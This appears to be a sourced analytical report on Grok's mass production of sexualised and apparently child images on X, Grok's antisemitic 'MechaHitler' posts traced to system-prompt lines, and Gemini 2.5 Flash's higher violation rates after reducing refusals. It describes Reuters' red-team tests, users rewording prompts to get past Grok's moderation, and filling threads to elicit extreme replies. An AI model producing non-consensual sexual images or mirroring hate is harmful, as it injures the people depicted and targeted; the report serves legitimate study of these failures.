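| Musk told engineers to make Grok more "based" | Named source: Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and is in a custody dispute with him |

The waiver is the best-documented evidence, but it does not show what xAI wanted to teach Grok, because people who train a model to refuse sexual requests or who build a filter also have to look at sexual material. The evidence about purpose comes from a manager, who described a stream of sexually charged audio that arrived as the team worked to train Grok to engage in such conversations. Some of the audio came from people talking to the chatbot in Tesla cars.

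Labelling can also train a model either to produce nude images or to refuse to, depending on whether tutors mark such images as good or bad replies. The worker who gave the 90% estimate had learned that it was now fine to label AI-generated nude images of people, but Siddiqui and colleagues do not say which labels xAI wanted. The older advice had a drawback too, because a model that gets no labels on sexual requests does not learn from them to refuse sexual content, just as it does not learn to produce it.

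Business Insider (2025) had reported five months earlier that some xAI workers had come across explicit content in their work, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This supports the claim that tutors were seeing explicit material in 2025, but not any claim about how xAI used it.

The 90% estimate is weak evidence about Grok as a whole, because it comes from one person's recollection of the requests they happened to receive. The worker began to see undressing requests in spring 2025, and by then Grok was already complying with some in public. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind non-consensual intimate images, cites a May 2025 report by the technology site 404 Media that Grok would remove women's clothes on X. If the labelling advice changed only in the summer, it cannot have caused Grok's behaviour in May.

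"User active seconds" measured how long people spent conversing with Grok. A company that judges its chatbot by this measure has a reason to want fewer refusals, since a user who gets one may leave. The Post's sources say Musk championed the measure in meetings, but they don't say xAI used it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which would have had a more direct effect on Grok.

The size of the safety team is one of the most repeated details. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, attributes it to internal documents, whereas the Post attributes it to two people. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of members. But the Grok team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its size does not show how many people were checking image edits. A small group of senior leaders was responsible for dealing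 with other widespread harms, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment, and X did not respond to a separate one.

### From companion characters to photo editing on X

xAI's products changed over the same months, in ways that anyone could see. Weeks after Musk returned to the company, it released Ani, a flirtatious companion character. Source code that the Post obtained and verified contained Ani's standing instructions, which told the character to be jealous and possessive, to expect the user's undivided adoration and to be sexually forthcoming. These instructions work like a system prompt, so they required no new training. Standing instructions also played a part in Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025.

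In August 2025, xAI introduced a "spicy" mode that could generate photorealistic nudity, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) xAI later added the ability to edit existing images, and in December it built the editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

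Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared Grok-made images, including one of himself in swimwear. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images Grok posted for the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, using data from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

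### How many of the images were sexualised

The best-known estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. CCDH used a broad definition of harm, as it did in its tests of ChatGPT. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classified 12,995 as sexualised, and 101 of these as probably showing children, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

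Each image in the sample stands for about 231 images on X, which gives the two totals:

12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million

101 × 231 ≈ 23,300

If the sample was random and the images were classified correctly, the first total has a margin of error of about 31,000 at 95% confidence. The figure for children is based on far fewer images, so its margin is much larger relative to its size, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

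Classification errors could matter more than chance. CCDH used an AI tool to identify sexualised images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, but a CCDH spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Both could be true if people checked the tool's results, but it is unclear how many images they checked. The number of children is especially sensitive to mistakes. If CCDH wrongly flagged one in every thousand images as a sexualised image of a child, that would account for about 20 of the 101. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, so CCDH could have missed some children as well as mistaken some adults for children.

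CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it was a photorealistic picture of someone in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. This definition is broad enough that a holiday photograph could qualify. CCDH did not examine the requests, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures that Grok made from text alone, and it does not show how many people had consented. The 3 million figure is therefore an estimate of sexualised pictures, not of illegal images or victims.

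Two other teams made their own counts. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images from 1–7 January and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests.

| Count | What it measured | Share of images | Estimated total |
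|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |
| CCDH | Sexualised images that appeared to show children | 0.5% | 23,338 |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |
| AI Forensics | People who appeared to be 18 or younger | 2% | None given |

The shares differ partly because the teams counted different things. The New York Times left out men and children and aimed for a conservative figure. AI Forensics' 2% covers all pictures of young people, sexualised or not, and includes 18-year-olds, so it does not contradict CCDH's 0.5%. Using different methods, all three teams found that a large part of what Grok posted showed people in revealing clothing or sexual poses.

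Earlier counts were much lower than CCDH's total, which works out at about 273,000 images a day. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that a researcher, Genevieve Oh, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, conservatively estimated that there was about one non-consensual image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. Researchers who watch a stream of posts can miss most of them, and the earlier researchers may also have used narrower definitions.

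Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". CCDH's figures do not directly contradict him, because they include images of children in swimwear. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) is more relevant to his claim. It reports that analysts at the foundation, a British charity, found topless images of girls on a dark web forum whose users said they had made them with Grok. The attribution to Grok relies on those users' claims.

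### Possible causes

A product like Grok usually combines a language model, which interprets the request, with an image model, which makes the picture. The total number of undressed pictures depends on two things:

images produced = requests × share of requests fulfilled

The feature's release inside X best explains the sudden rise. If Grok was already fulfilling about 90% of undressing requests in the months before, as the worker estimated, that share could have risen by at most a ninth, and nearly all of the increase in those pictures would have come from more people asking. The feature was free and public, it worked on photographs already on the site, and Musk advertised it to his followers. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike" other image-altering services.

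The release does not explain why Grok complied. The image model must have been able to alter a photograph realistically, but that alone does not explain it either. When Reuters journalists later made similar requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three declined to make any image. Their developers had trained them to refuse, blocked such requests with filters, or both.

Product settings probably made Grok's task harder. Musk said that in the United States, with adult settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". A company with this rule must decide, for every request, whether the person is real and whether they are an adult, while a company that bans all nudity needs only to detect it. Months before the images spread, Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, warned in Business Insider that a company without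 a hard line would have "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

X's filters were poorly suited to the new images. X typically looked for child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, one person told the Post. A newly altered photograph would not match anything in such a database. Two people said X's safety staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact with concerns.

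The changed labelling may have made Grok more willing to fulfil these requests, or better at it, but the evidence does not show how much. The Post's sources connect the new advice to work on Grok's image generator but do not name a model version trained on the labels. The 404 Media article shows that Grok was already undressing people before the summer, so the older advice had not prevented it.

A more serious claim about training data remains an allegation. A woman whose childhood abuse appears in images that have circulated for nearly two decades is suing xAI in California. She alleges that Grok drew on those images to make new ones, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued For Using Child Survivor Photos*. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that she also claims xAI feeds Grok's sexual outputs back into its training. A resemblance between the pictures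 would not prove that Grok was trained on the originals, because Grok can edit a photograph that a user supplies, and an image model can combine things it learned separately. Only xAI's records could show what the training data contained.

xAI made its late-stage pivot between product releases. It changed its labelling advice in 2025 and then released companions, a "spicy" mode and photo editing over several months. The reporting does not show that xAI changed its aims late in any one known training run. No outsider has had access to a controlled pair of Grok models that would isolate the effect of the labels.

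### The January restrictions

On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to users who paid for some premium features. The number of images fell sharply. Critics objected that X had turned an abusive practice into a paid service.

On 14 January X went further, saying that nobody would be able to prompt Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. X also said it would block users from creating such images "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Conger and colleagues found that the account afterwards largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to generate sexual content in private.

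Grok's different results on X and in the app suggest that xAI changed a setting or a filter on X rather than retraining the model. A retrained model would probably have behaved more cautiously everywhere, and xAI hardly had time to retrain Grok in a few days. The company could therefore have introduced a similar restriction before the release.

Reuters tested the new limits twice. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other, fully dressed, and asked it to make the images sexually provocative or humiliating. In many cases they told Grok that the person pictured had not consented or was especially vulnerable. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results.

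| Test | Requests | Images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the image would be used to degrade the person. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the tests do not show whether Grok would have refused those.

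Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second test came from a change to Grok or from chance. With so few requests, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if Grok's behaviour had stayed the same. It is also unclear how often the model itself refused. Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times in all, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no reply, returned a generic error message or showed a different, apparently invented person. A generic error could come from an outside filter, while calling the request inappropriate suggests, but does not prove, that the model itself declined.

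Musk had blamed bad outputs on "adversarial hacking" of prompts, which he said sometimes makes Grok do something unexpected. He said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and that xAI fixes such bugs immediately. In January, 404 Media did report on a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly found ways around Grok's limits. But the Reuters reporters needed no special technique. They stated plainly what they wanted and often gave Grok reasons to refuse. xAI answered Reuters' questions with a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

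X was also slow to remove existing images. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view it.

### Investigations still without a ruling

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions. Authorities in France, Germany, Australia, India and elsewhere opened investigations. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered the company to stop generating non-consensual explicit imagery.

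The two most closely watched investigations concern X more than Grok's training. On 26 January the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed the risks before it deployed Grok's functions. The case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle published her analysis.

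Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, it could find a breach without deciding what Grok learned from its training data, because the duty is to assess risks.

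Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation of X in January. In an October 2026 update, Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence on X's risk assessment, reporting tools and moderation decisions. It still had to decide whether X had complied with the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X did not comply, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision.

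The Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots, so Ofcom could not investigate images that people made in the standalone Grok service and negotiated changes instead. xAI, which became SpaceXAI in July 2026 after a merger with Musk's rocket company, first blocked the standalone service from creating images of real people in revealing clothing. One of the Reuters reporters who obtained such an image in January was in London, so the block may have started later, missed some requests or not covered the version the reporter used.

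SpaceXAI has since stopped people with British internet addresses from creating, viewing or sharing pornographic content with standalone Grok's image tools. It has also restricted Ani and the other companions from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. These limits apply to a product in one country and do not show that the company has retrained the underlying models.

French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a March 2026 article in *Le Monde* cited by Vergnolle. Downloads of the Grok app rose during the controversy, with the daily average 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period in December, according to Sensor Tower figures in the Post. This increase is not evidence of intent, because a company can benefit from a scandal it did not plan.

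The EU has also banned systems that generate or alter sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect in early December 2026, and the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Many of the pictures in CCDH's count would probably fall outside this ban because they were revealing but not explicit, or showed no real person.

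### The lawsuits and xAI's defence

St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, and that xAI failed to remove the altered images after she complained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

Three teenagers in Tennessee later brought a class action. In July it grew to five plaintiffs and added Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. One of the new plaintiffs alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from a single childhood photograph. According to WXXI News' *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), her lawyer says police told her that he chose Grok because it was more responsive than other models. That account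 has passed through several people, and no court has tested it. Chen's *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* (2026) reports that another woman took legal action in August with a similar allegation about her own childhood photographs. The California case about Grok's training data is a separate class action.

xAI's own legal position appears in a suit it filed in July against a man in South Carolina, whom police had arrested on charges of creating explicit images of minors. The company calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports. It says that Grok refused the man's prompts and that he kept altering them to get around its moderation, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. This defence puts the blame on a determined user, but it also concedes that rewording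 could defeat the safeguards. It does not fit the Reuters tests, in which Grok usually complied without any such effort.

The company says it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and that these led to nearly 250 arrests in 2026. The number of reports doesn't measure their quality. The complaint in the stepfather's case alleges that SpaceXAI sent one report, without the images, and did not give investigators his internet address despite repeated requests. The center wrote in March that many companies send large numbers of reports without enough information to act on.

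After the January scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one building models to detect abuse and threats to children. Its later announcements have stressed other dangers. According to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), SpaceX claimed record results on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious biology and cybersecurity requests when it released Grok 4.7 in September 2026. Neither test covers sexual images, and Reuters ran its tests about eight months before that release.

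## The instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Six months before the image scandal, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praise for Hitler and violent sexual fantasies about a political commentator over part of a day. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in a 1992 video game. xAI traced the posts to a few lines of standing instructions and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. If that is right, a finished model's behaviour can change this much without any new training.

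### From the update to the shutdown

The Grok account replies when somebody tags it in a post. The model behind it receives a system prompt, the post and the surrounding thread. In May 2025, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of this prompt for a run of replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

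On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", the Daily Dot reports. xAI changed Grok's published prompt over that holiday weekend, according to Czopek (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It added instructions to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. By the morning of 8 July, users were complaining that Grok had turned to the right, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

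xAI attributes the extremist posts to a different change, which it had not published. It gave its account in a thread on X on the night of 11 July, and *Groks instructies* is a copy of that thread. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that runs before the bot writes its reply. The update unexpectedly added an old set of instructions to Grok's prompt. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 pm, a little over 16 hours after the update.

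xAI says it normally tests each new model, and then tests the complete bot with its system prompt, before releasing changes. It does not say whether this update skipped those tests or passed them.

### The three lines that xAI blamed

The old set contained eleven instructions. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran what it calls ablations. In an ablation, engineers take out one part of a system and check whether the behaviour changes. Here that would mean deleting a line, replaying the posts that had set Grok off, comparing the replies, and then restoring the line and trying the next. xAI blamed three lines:

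- One told Grok that it was not afraid of offending "politically correct" people.
- Another told it to pick up a post's tone, context and language and mirror them in its reply.
- The last told it to answer "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the original post had already said.

None of the instructions called for antisemitism or mentioned refusals. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that they made Grok ignore its "core values" in some circumstances to be engaging, and continue leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

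A system prompt can make a trained refusal less likely because it is part of the text that the model continues. Post-training also teaches models to follow their system prompts, so a badly chosen line can bring that training into conflict with the training to refuse.

The line about offence probably made the model less likely to refuse hateful questions or add caveats, because much of a chatbot's caution about such questions comes from trying not to offend. The line about tone required the model to match the user's post, with no exception for hateful posts. The third line discouraged refusals more indirectly, since a stock refusal is neither engaging nor much like what a person on X would write. Its ban on repetition may have made the replies worse, because a model that has to match a hateful post without restating it has to add something of its own.

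Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has proposed a "persona selection model", in which a language model can play a vast range of characters, including the assistant that users meet. On this view, the three lines described a different character, a provocative regular on X, for whom refusing would be out of character.

Copying the tone of a thread also creates a feedback loop. Suppose a user insults an ethnic group and asks Grok to comment. Grok matches the insult and adds to it, and its reply becomes part of the thread. When the next user asks a follow-up question, the model has two hostile posts to match, one of them its own. Anyone who wanted an extreme reply could fill the thread with hostile posts first. CBS News reports that Grok admitted several times that it had misidentified a person, then went on making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation. This is roughly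 what one would expect if a single correction influenced Grok's replies less than a thread full of hostile posts.

A later experiment supports the idea that text in the prompt can change a model this much. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler in question-and-answer form. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its score for good behaviour on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 without any further training. The change followed an S-shaped curve, with a large effect only after the first few facts. The experiment used a different model and a different kind of text, so it makes xAI's account more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

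### What the test left out

xAI investigated itself, and its account gives no number of trials and no failure rates with and without each line. The design has a limit too, even if xAI carried it out perfectly. Ablations vary the instructions and keep the model fixed, so they cannot show how much the model's training contributed.

Suppose each of the three lines cuts the odds of refusing a hateful request (the chance of refusing divided by the chance of complying) to a fifth of their previous value.

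| Invented chance of refusing | Weakly trained model | Strongly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None of the lines | 98% | 99.9% |
| One line | 91% | 99.5% |
| Two lines | 66% | 97.6% |
| All three lines | 28% | 88.9% |

Without the three lines, the two models are hard to tell apart. With all three, the weakly trained model answers most hateful requests, while the other still refuses nearly nine in ten. Engineers who tested only the weakly trained model would find that removing any one line raised refusals from 28% to 66%. They would correctly conclude that each line mattered, but the test would not show them that the model's training was weak.

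Grok was probably closer to the first column. Grok 3 wrote the posts, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. In *Grok Grok*, an early assessment, Zvi called the model "trivial to jailbreak", meaning that users could easily get around its limits with prompts.

xAI's own tests of the next model point the same way. It released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the shutdown. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published in August, reports that the model refused "far more harmful requests" when its system prompt contained the refusal policy. That is a separate model and the requests were not hateful threads, but it suggests that xAI relied on standing instructions for much of Grok's caution. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, the page on which it offers the model to customers, also warns that Grok 4 was less aligned than other models it had evaluated and sold directly,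 with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests.

Later figures are much better. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0% on harmful chat requests, and of at most 2% when the tests included jailbreaks, including a category called "system jailbreak". If that category means hostile system prompts, as the name implies, the newer model resists bad instructions well. But xAI again did the testing itself, and the tests covered harmful requests in general.

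### Whether instructions were enough

The best evidence for xAI's account is that Grok seems to have behaved normally elsewhere. xAI says that no other service using its models was affected. *No Grok No*, a commentary written the day after the shutdown, says that by all reports the private version of Grok had not changed in this way. If both versions ran on the same model, training alone cannot explain the difference. But the private version had no public threads to imitate, so the difference could come from the three lines, from what users had written in those threads, or from both.

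The New York Times later ran Grok with the system prompts xAI had used at different times and asked it 41 political questions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. Instructions could therefore shift Grok's politics substantially in a few days. The test covered only political leanings, which should be much easier to shift than a refusal to praise Hitler.

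The dates fit xAI's account less well, because the Daily Dot mentions strange Grok replies from as early as 5 July, two days before the update. The published prompt may explain some of them. An observer quoted in *No Grok No* pointed out that xAI had recently removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. Without those lines, Grok would have been more likely to treat a hostile post as fact. In that case, Grok's instructions were still the cause, but not only the three that xAI named.

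xAI also deleted the line about politically incorrect claims after the posts, then restored an earlier prompt containing it on 15 July. The Decoder describes no second outbreak, so the line was probably not enough on its own. By then, though, xAI had said it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted, which could have hidden a relapse.

Musk said Grok made the posts because it was "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". He later called the cause "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok", as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports. The two remarks are compatible, because instructions to match a user's tone make a model more compliant. But manipulation cannot explain all of the posts, since Engadget notes that Grok sometimes brought up Nazi themes without being asked. The historian Angus Johnston also rejected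 the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

Several commentators doubted that a prompt could make a well-trained model produce such posts. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, guessed that the published lines about media bias and political correctness were the cause, but then added an objection from another developer, Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a change of system prompt. *No Grok No* is "very confident" that the line about politically incorrect claims would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These judgments concern the published prompt, which looks fairly innocuous. The unpublished instructions were more provocative and included one to be "maximally based" ("based" is internet slang for defiantly outspoken).

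In the closest thing to an independent replication, *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, Guive gave part of that unpublished set of instructions to a Llama 3.1 base model, which has had no post-training. He reproduced Grok's answers on three of the subjects that had caused the scandal. He renamed the assistant "Grak" to keep the model from imitating Grok based on its training data. When a reader objected that the name was too similar, he changed it to "Elvira" and got the same behaviour, though it took more attempts.

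This falls well short of confirming xAI's account, because a base model has no trained refusals for instructions to overcome. Guive also added sample conversations based on replies to a post in which Musk had asked for "divisive facts" to train Grok on. When another reader wrote that the system prompt alone had not reproduced the behaviour, Guive answered that he had used the sample conversations to approximate fine-tuning, which he thought xAI had probably done.

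### What is known about Grok's training that summer

Musk posted his request for "divisive facts" on 21 June, less than three weeks before the incident. The request shows that he wanted to train Grok on politically incorrect material. There is no public record of whether xAI did so, or whether the resulting model was running on 8 July. The company was changing how its staff labelled sexual content at about the same time, but that is weak evidence about hate speech.

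Experts who spoke to Cooper (2025) for *The American Prospect* thought Musk was almost certainly having Grok fine-tuned, its system prompt changed, or both. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who once worked at Twitter, considered a change in training more likely, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. He spoke before xAI disclosed the additional instructions, and might have given them more weight had he known of them.

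If xAI did fine-tune Grok on such replies, the fine-tuning could have changed more than Grok's political opinions. Cooper and *No Grok No* both raise the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Such a model might seem normal under a careful prompt and become extreme under a provocative one. That would fit the July events, but so would a model with weak refusals and no such fine-tuning.

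xAI's own remarks do not settle the matter. On 8 July it said that posts by users helped it "update the model where training could be improved", yet its later account put the whole problem outside the model. On 13 July, Musk complained that the political right "doesn't write very much" and that there was little in the middle, as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* shows. A shortage of suitable writing is a problem of training data, and deleting three lines from a prompt would not solve it.

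Grok 4 soon gave another reason to doubt that the old instructions were the only weakness. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. Willison (2025) reports that xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring Grok's answers to come from its own independent analysis. xAI made this change only days after it said it had removed the code responsible for the original posts.

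Outsiders had few documents to check any of this against. xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading companies publish (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* still found that xAI did not directly address one of the report's questions about the use of customers' data in training.

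xAI could test whether training or the added instructions caused the posts by replaying the same threads through two Grok models, the one from before Musk's June request and the one running on 8 July, each with and without the added lines. If both models produced the posts only when the lines were present, the instructions would be the main cause. If only the July model did, training would have made the instructions dangerous. Outside researchers could do part of this by giving other companies' finished chatbots the full set of lines with comparable threads and counting the refusals.

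## Gemini's safety scores and its training to follow instructions

xAI blamed three lines of instructions for Grok's posts without publishing failure rates. Google does publish safety figures. Most new versions of Gemini, its family of chatbot models, come with a model card, a short document that compares the model with an earlier one. In 2025 one of these cards recorded a decline. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), the April preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash broke Google's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash did, by 4.1% on text prompts and 9.6% on prompts with images. The version that Google put on general release in June did worse still, at 8.7% and 12.9%.

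Google wanted Gemini to follow instructions more closely and refuse fewer harmless requests. Google says the higher figures for rule-breaking are partly a side effect of those changes and partly measurement error.

### What the percentages measure

Google sends each model a set of test prompts, and an automated grader checks the replies against Google's content policies. The policies cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. One test uses written prompts, another uses prompts with images, and a third covers several languages.

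The published figures are what Google calls absolute percentage changes, or differences in percentage points:

change = new model's violation rate − old model's violation rate

A plus sign therefore means more violations. The card doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how large the increases were relative to them. If Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the rules on 10% of the text prompts, the April preview did so on 14.1% and the June release on 18.7%. If 2.0 Flash started at only 2%, the June release reached 10.7%, more than five times the old rate.

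For two other measures on the card, a higher score is better. The June release scored 12.7 points higher on tone, which covers how objective the model sounds when it refuses, and 33.5 points higher on following instructions while remaining safe.

### Google's explanation

According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused many harmless requests. For Gemini 2.5, Google worked on helpfulness and instruction-following specifically to reduce those refusals. The model was supposed to refuse only if no reply could meet the user's goals within the policy.

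Google trained Gemini for this in two stages. During supervised training, it looked for replies that broke a policy and refusals where a helpful, permitted answer existed, then corrected both using generated data and human editors. During reinforcement learning, it used one scoring model trained on people's comparisons of replies and another that graded replies against written criteria, which Google could change without collecting new data.

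A model that answers more sensitive requests gives the automated grader more chances to make mistakes. Suppose an old model answers 300 of 1,000 sensitive prompts and a new one answers 600, all within the rules, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of the answers. The measured violation rate rises from 1.5% to 3%. Google says such false positives account for some of the increase, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. In this example, the grader would have to misjudge 29% of the answers to produce a rise of 8.7 points.

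Google says its staff reviewed the flagged replies by hand and found that they were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". The real violations were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction. A novelist might welcome some of these replies even though they broke Google's policy. Google doesn't say how many of the flagged replies were false positives, which matters because grading errors and mild violations need different fixes.

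Another test in the technical report supports the claim that the increase was narrow. Google uses Gemini models as attackers that search for requests the target model will handle badly, and other models judge the results. On dangerous content, the attackers found violations in 25.2% of cases for 2.0 Flash and 26.9% for 2.5 Flash, while failures to be helpful fell from 8.1% to 6.6%. These rates come from a search for weaknesses, so they are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. But the small increase suggests that 2.5 Flash had not become much more willing to help with dangerous acts.

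A separate group at Google also tested the model with prompts that the developers had not seen. The group found content safety similar to that of 2.0 Flash, although the card gives no figures.

The size of the decline is less certain than the model card suggests. The technical report compares both Flash models with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. Subtracting one model's results from the other's should give roughly the same differences as the card, which Google updated nine days later.

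| Change in violations, 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | Calculated from the report, 17 June 2025 | Model card, 26 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | +4.5 points | +8.7 points |
| Several languages | +8.9 points | +1.55 points |
| Images | +1.2 points | +12.9 points |

The results in the two documents probably come from different test prompts or graders. Google says it regularly changes its tests, and these changes appear to affect the scores as much as the differences between models do. Still, both documents show that violations rose on all three measures.

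The report also compares both models with Gemini 1.5 Flash on text. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 12.7 points fewer violations than 1.5 Flash but scored 13.2 points lower on helpfulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 8.2 points fewer violations than 1.5 Flash and scored 13.6 points higher on helpfulness. The rise in text violations from 2.0 to 2.5 Flash therefore reversed about a third of the earlier safety gain, while helpfulness more than recovered.

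### The same measures in later models

The minus signs in later cards are easy to misread as declines in safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives a change of −3.9% for text safety, which must mean fewer violations, because the card describes the model as safer than its predecessor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, makes this explicit by printing "Lower is better" beside the safety figures.

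Google also replaced its measure of instruction-following with a measure of unjustified refusals, on which a lower score is also better. The table adds figures from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). All figures are changes in percentage points.

| New model | Compared with | Text violations | Violations in several languages | Image violations | Unjustified refusals |
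|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| 3 Flash, December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
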